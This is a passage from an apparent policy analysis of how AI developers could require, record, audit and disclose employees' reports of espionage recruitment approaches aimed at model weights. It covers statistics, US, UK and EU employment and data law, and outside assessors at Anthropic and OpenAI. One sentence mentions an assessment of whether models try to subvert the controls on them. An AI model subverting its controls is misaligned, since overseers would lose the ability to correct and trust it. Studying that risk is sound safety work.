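Records from the recruiter's side are the main exception. When an agency seizes a fake consultancy's servers or arrests the person who ran it, the files may list both people who sent documents and people who stopped replying. Yeo's collection of résumés, for example, would include people who went along with the approach. An employer could learn more about resistance from 20 names in such a source than from hundreds of its own contact reports.

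### No recruits among 30 approaches

Once an employer has an independent list of approaches, it can investigate what happened in each case, including those that staff didn't report. Suppose the list contains 30 approaches and the employer finds that nobody accepted. Although 30 is a small number, this is much better evidence of resistance than 30 contact reports, because the list didn't depend on employees' willingness to come forward.

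By the statistical rule of three, if an event doesn't happen in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit for its true rate is about 3 ÷ n. With 30 approaches and no acceptances, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 10%. If staff accepted 10% of approaches, the chance of seeing no acceptances in 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, but the result can't rule out a lower one.

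| Approaches investigated, with no acceptances | Acceptance rate that is still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Few companies will ever learn of 300 approaches independently, so few could use this method to show that their staff accept fewer than 1% of approaches.

Before relying on the rule, an employer should also consider how well its investigations detect acceptances. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If an employer's investigations would detect only half of all acceptances, its 30 clean cases count as only about 15, and the upper limit rises from 10% to about 20%.

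Basiri and Brunsdon add that the rule should use the effective sample size, which may be much smaller than the number of records. For example, 30 copies of one clumsy message shouldn't be counted as 30 separate tests of whether a workforce resists recruitment.

### When one recruit is enough

An acceptance rate of 1% would be reassuring for many purposes, because an employer would mainly care about the average if each employee could do only a little damage. But where one recruit with access to a model's weights could do serious damage, the employer needs to know the chance that anyone at all accepts.

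If each approach has a 1% chance of success and the outcomes don't affect one another, the chance that all 100 approaches fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one employee is recruited is therefore about 63%, even though staff refuse 99% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, the acceptance rate would have to be no more than about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. By the rule of three, the company would need roughly 6,000 investigated approaches without an acceptance to demonstrate a rate that low.

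Recruiters look for the people most likely to agree, but this calculation assumes they pick at random. Imagine a company of 1,000 people in which 990 would never accept and ten always would. The average acceptance rate is again 1%. Suppose a recruiter uses signs of debt or resentment to narrow the search to 50 people, five of whom would accept. Ten approaches within that group have a 69% chance of reaching at least one of the five, slightly better than the odds from 100 approaches in the previous example. A company with the same average acceptance rate can therefore be much more exposed to a recruiter who chooses well.

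Access controls can reduce this risk even if staff are no more resistant. At the 1% rate, the chance that at least one of 100 approaches succeeds is 63%, but if a theft needs two insiders, at least two must succeed, and the chance of that is 26%. The chance is lower still if the two recruits must hold particular jobs, as they would under RAND's proposal that several people approve each copy of the weights.

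Prompt reporting can also help by cutting a campaign short. If an early report lets the security office block a recruiter after 20 approaches instead of 100, the chance of at least one recruit falls from 63% to 18%.

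## May an ordinary employer require staff to report approaches?

An ordinary employer can probably require staff to report attempts to recruit them, as long as the rule is narrow. But private employers in the United States, the UK and the EU have no general statutory power to demand such reports, and a carelessly drafted rule could break several laws. Contact reporting is therefore not automatically a lawful alternative to fake bribes and threats, which raise obvious legal objections.

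### What a private employer lacks

People accept the government's reporting rules as a condition of getting clearance to see classified information. A private employer must rely on the employment contract and general law. In nearly every US state, it can still add a reporting duty as a condition of keeping the job, provided the duty is lawful. British employees must follow lawful and reasonable instructions, but since *Bell v Lever Brothers* (1932) the courts have not generally expected ordinary employees to volunteer their own misconduct. A British employer that wants staff to report having already taken a recruiter's money therefore needs to say so in the contract.

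The clearest difference concerns defamation. An employee may mistakenly report a "consultant" as a likely spy, or a colleague as the consultant's accomplice. According to eCFR, 32 CFR 117.8 cites case law under which a contractor may not be liable for defaming an employee in communications the rule requires it to make to a government agency.

That protection comes from *Becker v. Philco Corporation* (1967), a decision by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Philco, a defence contractor, had told the government that two of its employees might have compromised classified information. The employees said the company was acting on a tip from a disgruntled former colleague. The government suspended their clearances and they lost their jobs. The court assumed that Philco's report was untrue but still ruled for the company, because its contract gave it "no discretion" and required it to report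 even suspicions immediately. The judges reasoned that, in these circumstances, Philco deserved the same immunity as a federal official.

Chief Justice Earl Warren objected when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review *Becker v. Philco Corp* (1967). He wrote that the case affected the rights of "millions of workers" to protect their reputations. He called the absolute privilege "unwarranted" because the Defense Secretary had not tried to give contractors immunity from such claims.

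An AI developer that writes its own reporting rule can't defend itself against a defamation claim by saying that the government required the report. It would usually have to rely on a qualified privilege, which protects statements made in good faith to people with a legitimate interest in hearing them. An employer can lose this protection by acting maliciously or telling too many people. Stronger protection may cover some statements even when no rule requires them. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *No Defamation Liability for Statements made to FBI During Background Check* describes a failed claim against three supervisors at MITRE, a government contractor, who had answered the FBI's questions about a former employee. A company that has no government contract and volunteers a name is in a weaker position than those supervisors were.

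### A narrow duty and a broad one

A narrow duty to report would cover only suspected attempts, by anyone, to obtain secrets, gain access or cause harm from inside. A broad duty would cover all contacts with foreigners, much like the rules at some intelligence agencies. The table applies both duties to four contacts that an engineer at an AI developer might have.

| Contact | Narrow duty | Broad duty | Main legal risk in requiring a report |
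|---|---|---|---|
| An American friend offers $50,000 for model weights | Report | No report | Defamation, if the employee is mistaken |
| A cousin in Brazil telephones | No report | Report | National-origin discrimination, data protection |
| A Canadian union organiser asks about pay | No report | Report | Labour law |
| An EU official asks about a safety problem | No report | Report | Whistleblower law |

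The broad duty requires staff to report three contacts that the employer has little reason to know about, but it doesn't cover the bribe. An employer could cover the bribe by combining the two duties, but would then take on the legal risks of both.

### Labour law and overbroad rules

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces it, can strike down a workplace rule that discourages them from doing so, even if the employer has never applied the rule.

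The closest precedent is the NLRB's *DirectTV U.S. DirecTV Holdings, LLC* (2013). The satellite television company's handbook told installers to contact its security department, which would handle the matter, if law enforcement wanted to interview them or get information about an employee. The Board found the rule unlawful because staff would reasonably think it covered the Board's own investigators and other officials who ask about wages and conditions. The Board accepted that an employer may sometimes have good reason to know of law enforcement interviews, for instance so that an employee can have a lawyer present, but DirecTV's rule didn't separate those situations from contacts that the law protects.

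DirecTV posted disclaimers nearly a year after issuing the rules. The Board held that this was too late and that the company had not admitted doing anything wrong. An employer should therefore put the exceptions in the original rule. The decision is more useful as a guide to the Board's reasoning than as binding precedent, because the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* meant that two of the three Board members who decided the case had been invalidly appointed.

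The Board also rejected DirecTV's ban on discussing "details about your job" with outsiders. A company that copies the government's guidance could face the same objection, because DCSA's pamphlet for contractors treats anyone who asks about an employee's coworkers or job duties as a possible suspicious contact, and union organisers ask about both.

The current test comes from the NLRB's *Stericycle, Inc* (2023). The Board reads a rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the job and is thinking of exercising labour rights. If that employee could reasonably take the rule to restrict those rights, the Board presumes it unlawful, even if an innocent reading is just as reasonable. The employer's intentions don't matter. To rebut the presumption, the employer must prove that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not serve that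 interest.

Protecting model weights is surely a substantial interest. A narrow duty to report has a good chance of passing the rest of the test if the employer states plainly that it doesn't cover conversations about pay and conditions. A broad duty would probably fail, because the employer would have to explain why the narrow version wasn't enough.

*Stericycle* may not last. In a memorandum of 26 August 2026, the NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, said she was asking the Board to overturn it in a case about Honeywell. *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (Baisden, Primm and Veneman, 2026) presumes that she wants to return to the *Boeing* test of 2017, which weighs a rule's effect on employees against the employer's reasons without presuming that either side is right. That test would suit security rules better. The Board abandoned it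 in 2023, saying that it gave too much weight to employers' interests, according to Manatt's *NLRB Adopts New Standard for Employer Work Rules*.

The Board's new Republican majority has begun to reverse precedents, starting in September with one on workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. In October the Board upheld a Tesla rule on the use of company technology, but under a separate 2019 ruling, Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports. SHRM, the human resources association, reports that Carey has told regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime. An employer that drafts its rule to satisfy *Stericycle* should be safe under either test.

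### National-origin discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from treating staff worse because of their national origin. A rule requiring only Chinese-born engineers to report their foreign contacts would clearly breach it. Since *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), an employee who challenges such treatment needs to show only "some harm" to the terms of employment, not serious harm.

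A broad duty that applies to everyone is less obviously unlawful, but it still burdens people with family abroad most. An engineer who grew up in Shanghai might file a report every week, while a colleague from Ohio files none. If the security office treats frequent reports as a sign of risk and restricts the first engineer's access, he or she may lose projects and promotions. Title VII also forbids neutral rules with such unequal effects unless the employer shows that they are job-related and a business necessity. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give these "disparate impact" cases low priority, but employees can still bring them.

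Title VII has an exception for jobs subject to national security requirements under a statute or an executive order. This helps an employer that rejects someone who lacks a required clearance. An AI developer that merely believes its work matters to national security can't rely on the exception. British law is stricter in one respect, since the Equality Act 2010 protects nationality as well as national and ethnic origins.

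A narrow duty largely avoids the problem because it depends on what the outsider wanted rather than where the outsider came from. The contractor rule's phrase "regardless of nationality" is worth copying. But good drafting won't help much if the security office applies the rule unevenly, for example by ignoring a German consultant's questions and investigating the same questions from a Chinese one.

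### Contact with regulators

Employees must be able to talk to regulators without telling their employer. Staff may ask the National Labor Relations Board about violations "without your employer or anyone else being informed", according to an official notice of labour rights quoted in *National Association of Manufacturers et al v. Perez et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2015).

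Securities law has a similar rule, Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible violation. In 2023 the SEC charged the games company Activision Blizzard over separation agreements that required former employees to tell the company if the agency asked them for information. The duty to notify the company was enough for the charge, even though the agreements didn't forbid anyone to answer the SEC. Activision paid $35 million to settle this and a separate charge, without admitting or denying either. A contact-reporting rule that required staff to report any outsider who asks for confidential information would have the same flaw.

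California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further for developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. These developers may not adopt a rule or contract that prevents certain employees from disclosing a breach of the law's transparency requirements, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, and it forbids retaliation.

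This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out much of a developer's staff. It also doesn't mention foreign regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office. An older provision, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects employees more generally when they report suspected violations of law to a government agency. The safest course is to exempt all staff from reporting contact with any regulator, domestic or foreign.

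SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Contact reports can't be anonymous, so they should go through a separate channel. An employee who wants to warn of a dangerous model shouldn't have to report it to the office that looks for disloyal staff.

A recruiter can exploit the exemption by pretending to be a regulator. One who claims to work for the attorney general might well persuade an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. The employer can't prevent this by making staff check with the security office first, but it can give them the regulators' published telephone numbers and suggest that they confirm who is calling, or pay for an outside lawyer whom they can consult in confidence.

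### What European data protection law asks of a register

A file of contact reports contains personal data about the employee, the suspected recruiter, and sometimes colleagues and relatives. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart allow an employer to keep such a file only for a specified purpose and with a legal basis.

Consent is a poor legal basis for collecting these reports because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Most employers would rely on "legitimate interests" instead. They would have to show that the interest is real, that the data are necessary for it, and that it isn't outweighed by the interests of the people the data describe. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes the last of these tests for some purposes, including preventing crime, but the data must still be necessary.

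An employer will find it hard to show that a broad register is necessary. The details of a bribe offer help a company protect its weights, but a list of everyone's foreign friends mostly doesn't. Such a list may also reveal ethnic origin, religion or sexual relationships, which the law gives extra protection. A narrow register can also contain this kind of information, for example when someone reports a honeypot. The employer also needs specific legal authority to record accusations of crime, so the form should ask what happened and not invite staff to name an offence.

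The people whom staff report also have rights. An employer that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a month. It can hold back if telling them would seriously impair the purpose of keeping the data, which should cover a suspected recruiter under investigation. That exception would hardly cover an employee's cousin in Brazil, so an employer with a broad register might have to write to its employees' relatives to tell them it holds data on them.

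The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping a report, but the employer must choose one that it can justify. It should keep a report of an unfounded suspicion for months rather than years. A report of a confirmed approach may be useful for longer, because recruiters sometimes return. The GDPR doesn't apply to totals that can't identify anyone, so an employer can keep such annual counts indefinitely. In a small team, though, even "one report from the weights group" may identify someone.

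### When must staff representatives have a say?

Germany gives staff the strongest position. Its Works Constitution Act lets a works council elected by employees decide rules on conduct at work jointly with the employer. In 2008 the Federal Labour Court applied this right to Honeywell's standard procedure for reporting breaches of its code of conduct. A duty to report recruitment approaches would probably also need the council's agreement or, failing that, a ruling from an arbitration board.

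French employers with at least 50 staff must consult the elected works committee before they add a general reporting duty backed by discipline to their internal rules, and must send the rules to the labour inspector. The committee gives an opinion but has no veto. Britain has no general equivalent, though a recognised union may have negotiated a right to consultation, and employees of firms with 50 or more staff can request a formal consultation arrangement. Even where the law doesn't require it, asking staff about a draft is sensible, since the rule depends on their willingness to report approaches.

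### A duty with the best chance of being lawful

An employer could start from these eight clauses and adapt them to local law:

1. **What to report.** Staff must report any attempt by an outsider, of any nationality, to get them to hand over confidential technical information, give unauthorised access, or harm the company's systems from inside. Pay, working conditions and ordinary job offers are not confidential technical information.
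2. **Recognition.** The duty begins when the employee suspects such an attempt. Failing to see through a disguise is not a breach.
3. **Exceptions.** Nobody has to tell the company, before or afterwards, about contact with a regulator, the police or another public authority in any country, a union or their own lawyer. The same goes for contact with journalists about pay or conditions.
4. **Contents.** The report gives the date, the channel, what the outsider wanted and offered, how the employee responded, and whether anything changed hands. It does not ask for the employee's own nationality, religion or relationships.
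5. **Timing.** Staff report as soon as they reasonably can. The company accepts late reports and treats them more leniently than silence.
6. **Use.** The security office uses reports to investigate approaches and protect staff. Managers may not use them in decisions about pay, promotion or redundancy.
7. **Access and retention.** Only named security and legal staff can read the reports. They delete unfounded ones after six months and review the rest every year.
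8. **Protection and discipline.** Nobody suffers for an honest report that turns out to be mistaken. The company disciplines staff only for knowingly concealing an approach, for lying about it, or for what they did for the recruiter.

Clause 4 covers how the employee responded to the approach, which Directive 3 leaves out. The six-month period in clause 7 is a judgement rather than a legal limit.

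No court appears to have ruled on a private employer's general duty to report recruitment approaches, so it is unclear whether a company could lawfully dismiss someone who turned down a bribe and told nobody. The SEC applied its own rule to a notice requirement in Activision's case, but courts have not settled whether SB 53's ban on rules that "prevent" disclosure also covers rules that only require notice. An AI developer without government contracts might argue that the threat of espionage makes a broader duty a business necessity under Title VII, but that argument is untested in court.

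## How could an AI developer show outsiders what its reports mean?

Outsiders can't check what an AI developer says about its contact reports, because nobody outside the company sees the files. To make its figures believable, the developer would have to decide in advance what to count, record how each case ended, and let somebody independent compare the figures with the files. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let independent assessors inspect their safety or security work. These assessors could in principle check contact reports, but their published assignments are mainly about AI models.

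### What Anthropic has published about insiders

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. In October 2024 the company described non-binding plans for ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, which included teaching employees about insider risk and setting up "a structured insider threat program to incentivize risk reporting". This program is the closest thing on the page to contact reporting, but Anthropic doesn't specify there what staff would report, whether they would have to, or what the incentive would be.

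In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the threats that its ASL-3 security standard covers. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a revised footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. The standard therefore did not cover an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic's report that month on how it had met the standard lists "coercing employees to assist in attacks" among the methods it considered. The defences it describes are mostly technical. Anyone who needs the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The report's security section mentions "vetted vendors" of hardware, but not staff vetting, contact reports or any count of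 recruitment approaches.

The policy's third version, from February 2026, goes further. In his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats. He says the company recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's fourth security level. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic also aims to keep comprehensive records of critical development work and have AI search them for insider threats. Such a search might catch an employee who has started copying files for an outsider, but it would not find one who turned down a recruiter's offer made in person.

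RAND's advice on personnel includes strict limits on who can copy the weights, occasional integrity tests, and mock attacks that staff should report. A developer could use the mock attacks to measure how often staff report approaches it has staged, and compare that rate with the rate for real approaches.

Neither the policy's public history nor the security section of the 2025 report requires staff to report recruitment approaches or gives the number reported. Anthropic may well have an internal rule, since it has hired from the US intelligence community for internal risk roles. Its documents also can't show what OpenAI, Google or Meta ask of their employees.

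### What to record

The developer should write its definition before the year begins. It could adopt the narrow duty from the previous section, which covers attempts to recruit staff but not ordinary foreign contacts. It also needs a unit for counting approaches, and a sensible one is one outsider's contact with one employee, however many messages that involves. An outsider who sends the same message to ten engineers has then made ten approaches in a single campaign. The developer should count campaigns as well, or one clumsy mass mailing could dominate the year's figures.

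Each entry in the log then needs:

- the dates of the first contact, of the employee's first suspicion and of the report
- what the outsider wanted and offered
- how the employee responded, and whether anything changed hands
- how the security office found out (an unprompted report, a report made after a warning, or another source)
- how the case ended

Nobody should be able to delete an entry. If the office changes its mind about a case, it adds a dated correction.

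Two officers then sort the reports separately and discuss any disagreements. A report is rated confirmed if something beyond the employee's word, such as the original messages or a recorded conversation, shows that the outsider wanted something the definition covers. It is rated likely if the account fits a known method of recruitment but there is no such evidence, and unfounded if the office finds an innocent explanation. The Tesla employee's report would be confirmed, while an offer of $300 an article from "William Harrison" would be likely at most. Reports that are too vague to rate stay open, so that the office can't quietly dismiss them as unfounded.

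The developer can use the log to measure how much time a recruiter had to influence an employee before the report, and how quickly the employee acted on a suspicion. In the Tesla case, the first delay, from Kriuchkov's first message to the report, was at most 22 days, and the second, from his offer to the report, was at most four.

The most informative figure is the share of approaches that staff had already reported, out of those the developer knows about from other sources. The developer must leave out reports that people made only after a warning. It should also say how each unreported approach ended.

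Finally, the developer should state how many of the people with access to model weights the reporting system covers. An approval system like Anthropic's can presumably list everyone who asked for access during the year. Some of them may work for other organizations. Anthropic requires partners that handle its models to have their own insider threat protections, and a cloud company's engineer could be as useful to a spy as one of Anthropic's. The list should also include outside assessors who can access the weights. For each person, the developer can record whether the reporting duty applies and whether they answered a yearly question about recruitment approaches. The developer should keep a separate list of engineers who know how the models are trained, even if they never access the weights.

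### One year at an invented developer

The figures below are for an invented company with 2,000 people under its reporting duty, 120 of whom have access to model weights.

| Measure | Everyone | People with access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 2,000 | 120 |
| Reports received | 90 | 6 |
| Confirmed | 8 | 1 |
| Likely | 22 | 2 |
| Unfounded | 55 | 3 |
| Still open | 5 | 0 |
| Approaches known from other sources | 20 | 3 |
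| Of these, already reported by staff | 8 | 0 |
| Of these, accepted | 1 | 0 |
| Answered the yearly question | 1,700 | 84 |

A careful reader would look first at the 20 approaches that the company learned of from other sources, rather than the more impressive total of 90 reports. Staff had reported eight of the 20, or 40%, and one employee had accepted. Even if the 20 are typical of all approaches, the sample is so small that the 95% range for the underlying reporting rate runs from about 22% to 61%.

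The right-hand column is more worrying, though it proves little. People with access to weights reported none of the three approaches that the company learned of elsewhere. That could easily be chance, since a group that reports half of all approaches would fail to report three in a row one time in eight. But 36 of the 120 also didn't answer the yearly question. The security office should talk to those 36 first, and it couldn't have known that from the total of 90.

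### What outside assessors may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it lets assessors see the information and publish their conclusions. This reasoning applies equally to contact reports.

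According to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

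Most of a contact report log would fall outside those categories, though a company could route its investigations through lawyers and then claim privilege. Anthropic's redaction rights have also been wider than those categories in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An assessor of contact reports could do the same, so that readers would at least know that a figure exists and that the company withheld it.

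OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), who will examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests and says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information in Transluce's report, which would cover every number in a contact report log. Transluce can say whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and the unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

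None of the four assignments at OpenAI covers personnel security, as the company and the assessors describe them. Anthropic's case is less clear. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a pledge by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that embedded assessors would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. A published promise to log recruitment approaches might count as such a commitment. But METR's November assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's own report on the sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model excludes threats that involve intentional harm by people.

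### How an assessor could check the log

An assessor would need to take a random sample of log entries and check that the original reports exist and that the log describes them correctly. It would also need to check that every report in the security office's inbox and call records reached the log. The second check matters more, because a company with something to hide would leave cases out. The Defense Department's missing incident records, described earlier, suggest that many reports could also disappear without any intent to deceive. The assessor should also classify some cases without seeing the company's verdict, and ask randomly chosen employees in private whether they had ever reported an approach.

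OpenAI's current terms would make the last of these difficult. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

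Apollo also explains, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo, "I reported a bribe offer in March and never heard back", but the log has no such entry. To publish this, Apollo would have to find the engineer's original message or persuade OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers would probably never learn about the bribe offer.

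METR has better access at Anthropic but may not be the right auditor. Gyges argues that it has too few staff, that it isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last objection applies to almost any voluntary audit. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. This objection is stronger for contact reports than for tests of AI models, because an engineer who fell for a honeypot might not want a friend of a friend to read about it.

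Spotting a fake consultancy also takes different skills from testing a model. The firms that certify Anthropic's security under standards such as ISO 27001 already audit its controls, and could audit the log too. They could confirm that the company records what staff report, but not that staff report every approach. An agency such as the FBI or MI5 could help check this by comparing the approaches it knows about with the developer's log and telling the assessor how many were missing.

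Assessors should read the log on the developer's premises and take away only totals, because a record of which approaches the company has noticed would be very useful to the people who made them. Attackers also target assessors. METR has disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

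### How the figures can go wrong

The total number of reports is the easiest figure to inflate. Suppose managers at the invented company told each of its 2,000 people to file at least one report a year. Reports would rise from 90 to 2,000 or more, and nearly all of the new ones would be about junk mail and chatty strangers at conferences. If each report took an hour to check, they would occupy one officer for about a year, and a real bribe offer could wait in the queue for weeks. The number of confirmed cases would hardly change. The developer should therefore publish that number separately and never set a target for the total.

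A change of definition can do more damage because it can improve the best figure in the table. Suppose that six of the 20 independently known approaches at the invented company were blunt offers of money for secrets, and that staff reported five of those but only three of the other 14, which were friendlier and slower. If the company decides that only blunt offers count, the share reported rises from 40% (8 of 20) to 83% (5 of 6), although staff behaved no differently. If the company published its definition, and counted old cases again whenever the definition changed, outsiders could see that the new definition caused the rise.

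Punishing people who report late can make the figures look better too. Imagine ten employees who report after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 20, 40, 60 and 90 days. The company revokes the four slowest reporters' access, and the next year people in their position don't report. The median delay falls from three days to two, and the longest from 90 days to three. Staff appear to report faster, but the company no longer hears about slow, friendly recruitment, which is the kind it most needs to know about. An assessor could look for this by checking whether people who reported an approach lost access or promotions more often than their colleagues.

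Anthropic's policy against retaliation, which it updated in 2026 with more reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries, is meant for employees who think the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who wrote two paid articles for a fake consultancy has a different worry and would need a separate promise against retaliation.

Selective disclosure is harder to detect from the figures alone. A developer could publish only in good years, or publicise one loyal engineer and omit the colleague who took the money. It could also keep the list of independently known approaches short by not searching company mail, or by searching only for crude phrases that most staff would recognise and report. To guard against this, the developer can commit to publishing the same table every year, name the sources it searched, and let the assessor announce when a figure is missing. Bad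 figures in the first year may be a sign of honesty, because an employer that wants to know its weaknesses will find more unreported approaches than one that doesn't.

### Should the figures be public?

Governments disagree about whether to publish the number of contact reports they receive. The United States publishes the yearly total of contractors' suspicious contact reports. In September 2019 a journalist from ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, asked two Australian departments how many contact reports their staff had made in 2010, 2018 and 2019, whether the number was rising, and how many came from people with the highest security clearance. Emails released by the Australian Department of Defence include the foreign ministry's draft reply, which said that "statistics on security contact reports are sensitive and not for public release". The draft still needed final approval, so the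 ministry may have sent something different. Defence officials also decided not to give figures, because their department didn't own the scheme and because of "the specific nature of the reports".

A bare total could help a spy in a way that neither explanation covers. Unlike the employer, a foreign intelligence service knows how many approaches it has made. If a service has approached 50 people at one developer, and the developer announces 30 confirmed or likely reports from all sources, the service learns that at least 20 of its approaches went unreported or unrecognised, and it might then try harder there. A service would learn much less from the American total, which combines reports from thousands of facilities, far too many for any service to work out how its own approaches fared.

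The Australian caution therefore makes more sense for a single AI company than for a whole country. Developers could avoid this problem by pooling their figures. If eight companies had 240 confirmed or likely reports between them, a service that had made 50 approaches could not tell from the total how many of those had been reported. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic already shares its security experience, could collect the numbers. Pooling would also hide which company had the worst reporting rate, so each developer's assessor and board would still need that developer's own figures.

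Secrecy also has drawbacks. Staff who never hear what happened to their reports have less reason to make them, and investors and regulators would have only the company's word that its people resist recruitment. The table shows a possible compromise.

| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Definition, sorting rules and sources searched | Everyone |
| Number of reports, and the share of known approaches already reported | Everyone, but pooled with other developers or a year late |
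| Figures for people with access to weights | The assessor and the board |
| Individual cases | A few security and legal staff, and the assessor on the premises |

OpenAI and Anthropic each already have a body that could receive the confidential part. At OpenAI, it is the board committee that will get Transluce's full findings. At Anthropic, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

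Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every few months, would be a natural place for the public part. The company has disclosed awkward facts in them before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an August 2026 report, in which Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on the contractor chats for eleven months.

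*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for outside assessors OpenAI published in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for contact reports, because a recruiter who read that the people with access to weights had reported none of three approaches would know whom to approach next. The developer and the assessor should agree on a fixed limit, perhaps 90 days, so that the developer can't postpone publication indefinitely by saying it is still working on the problem.
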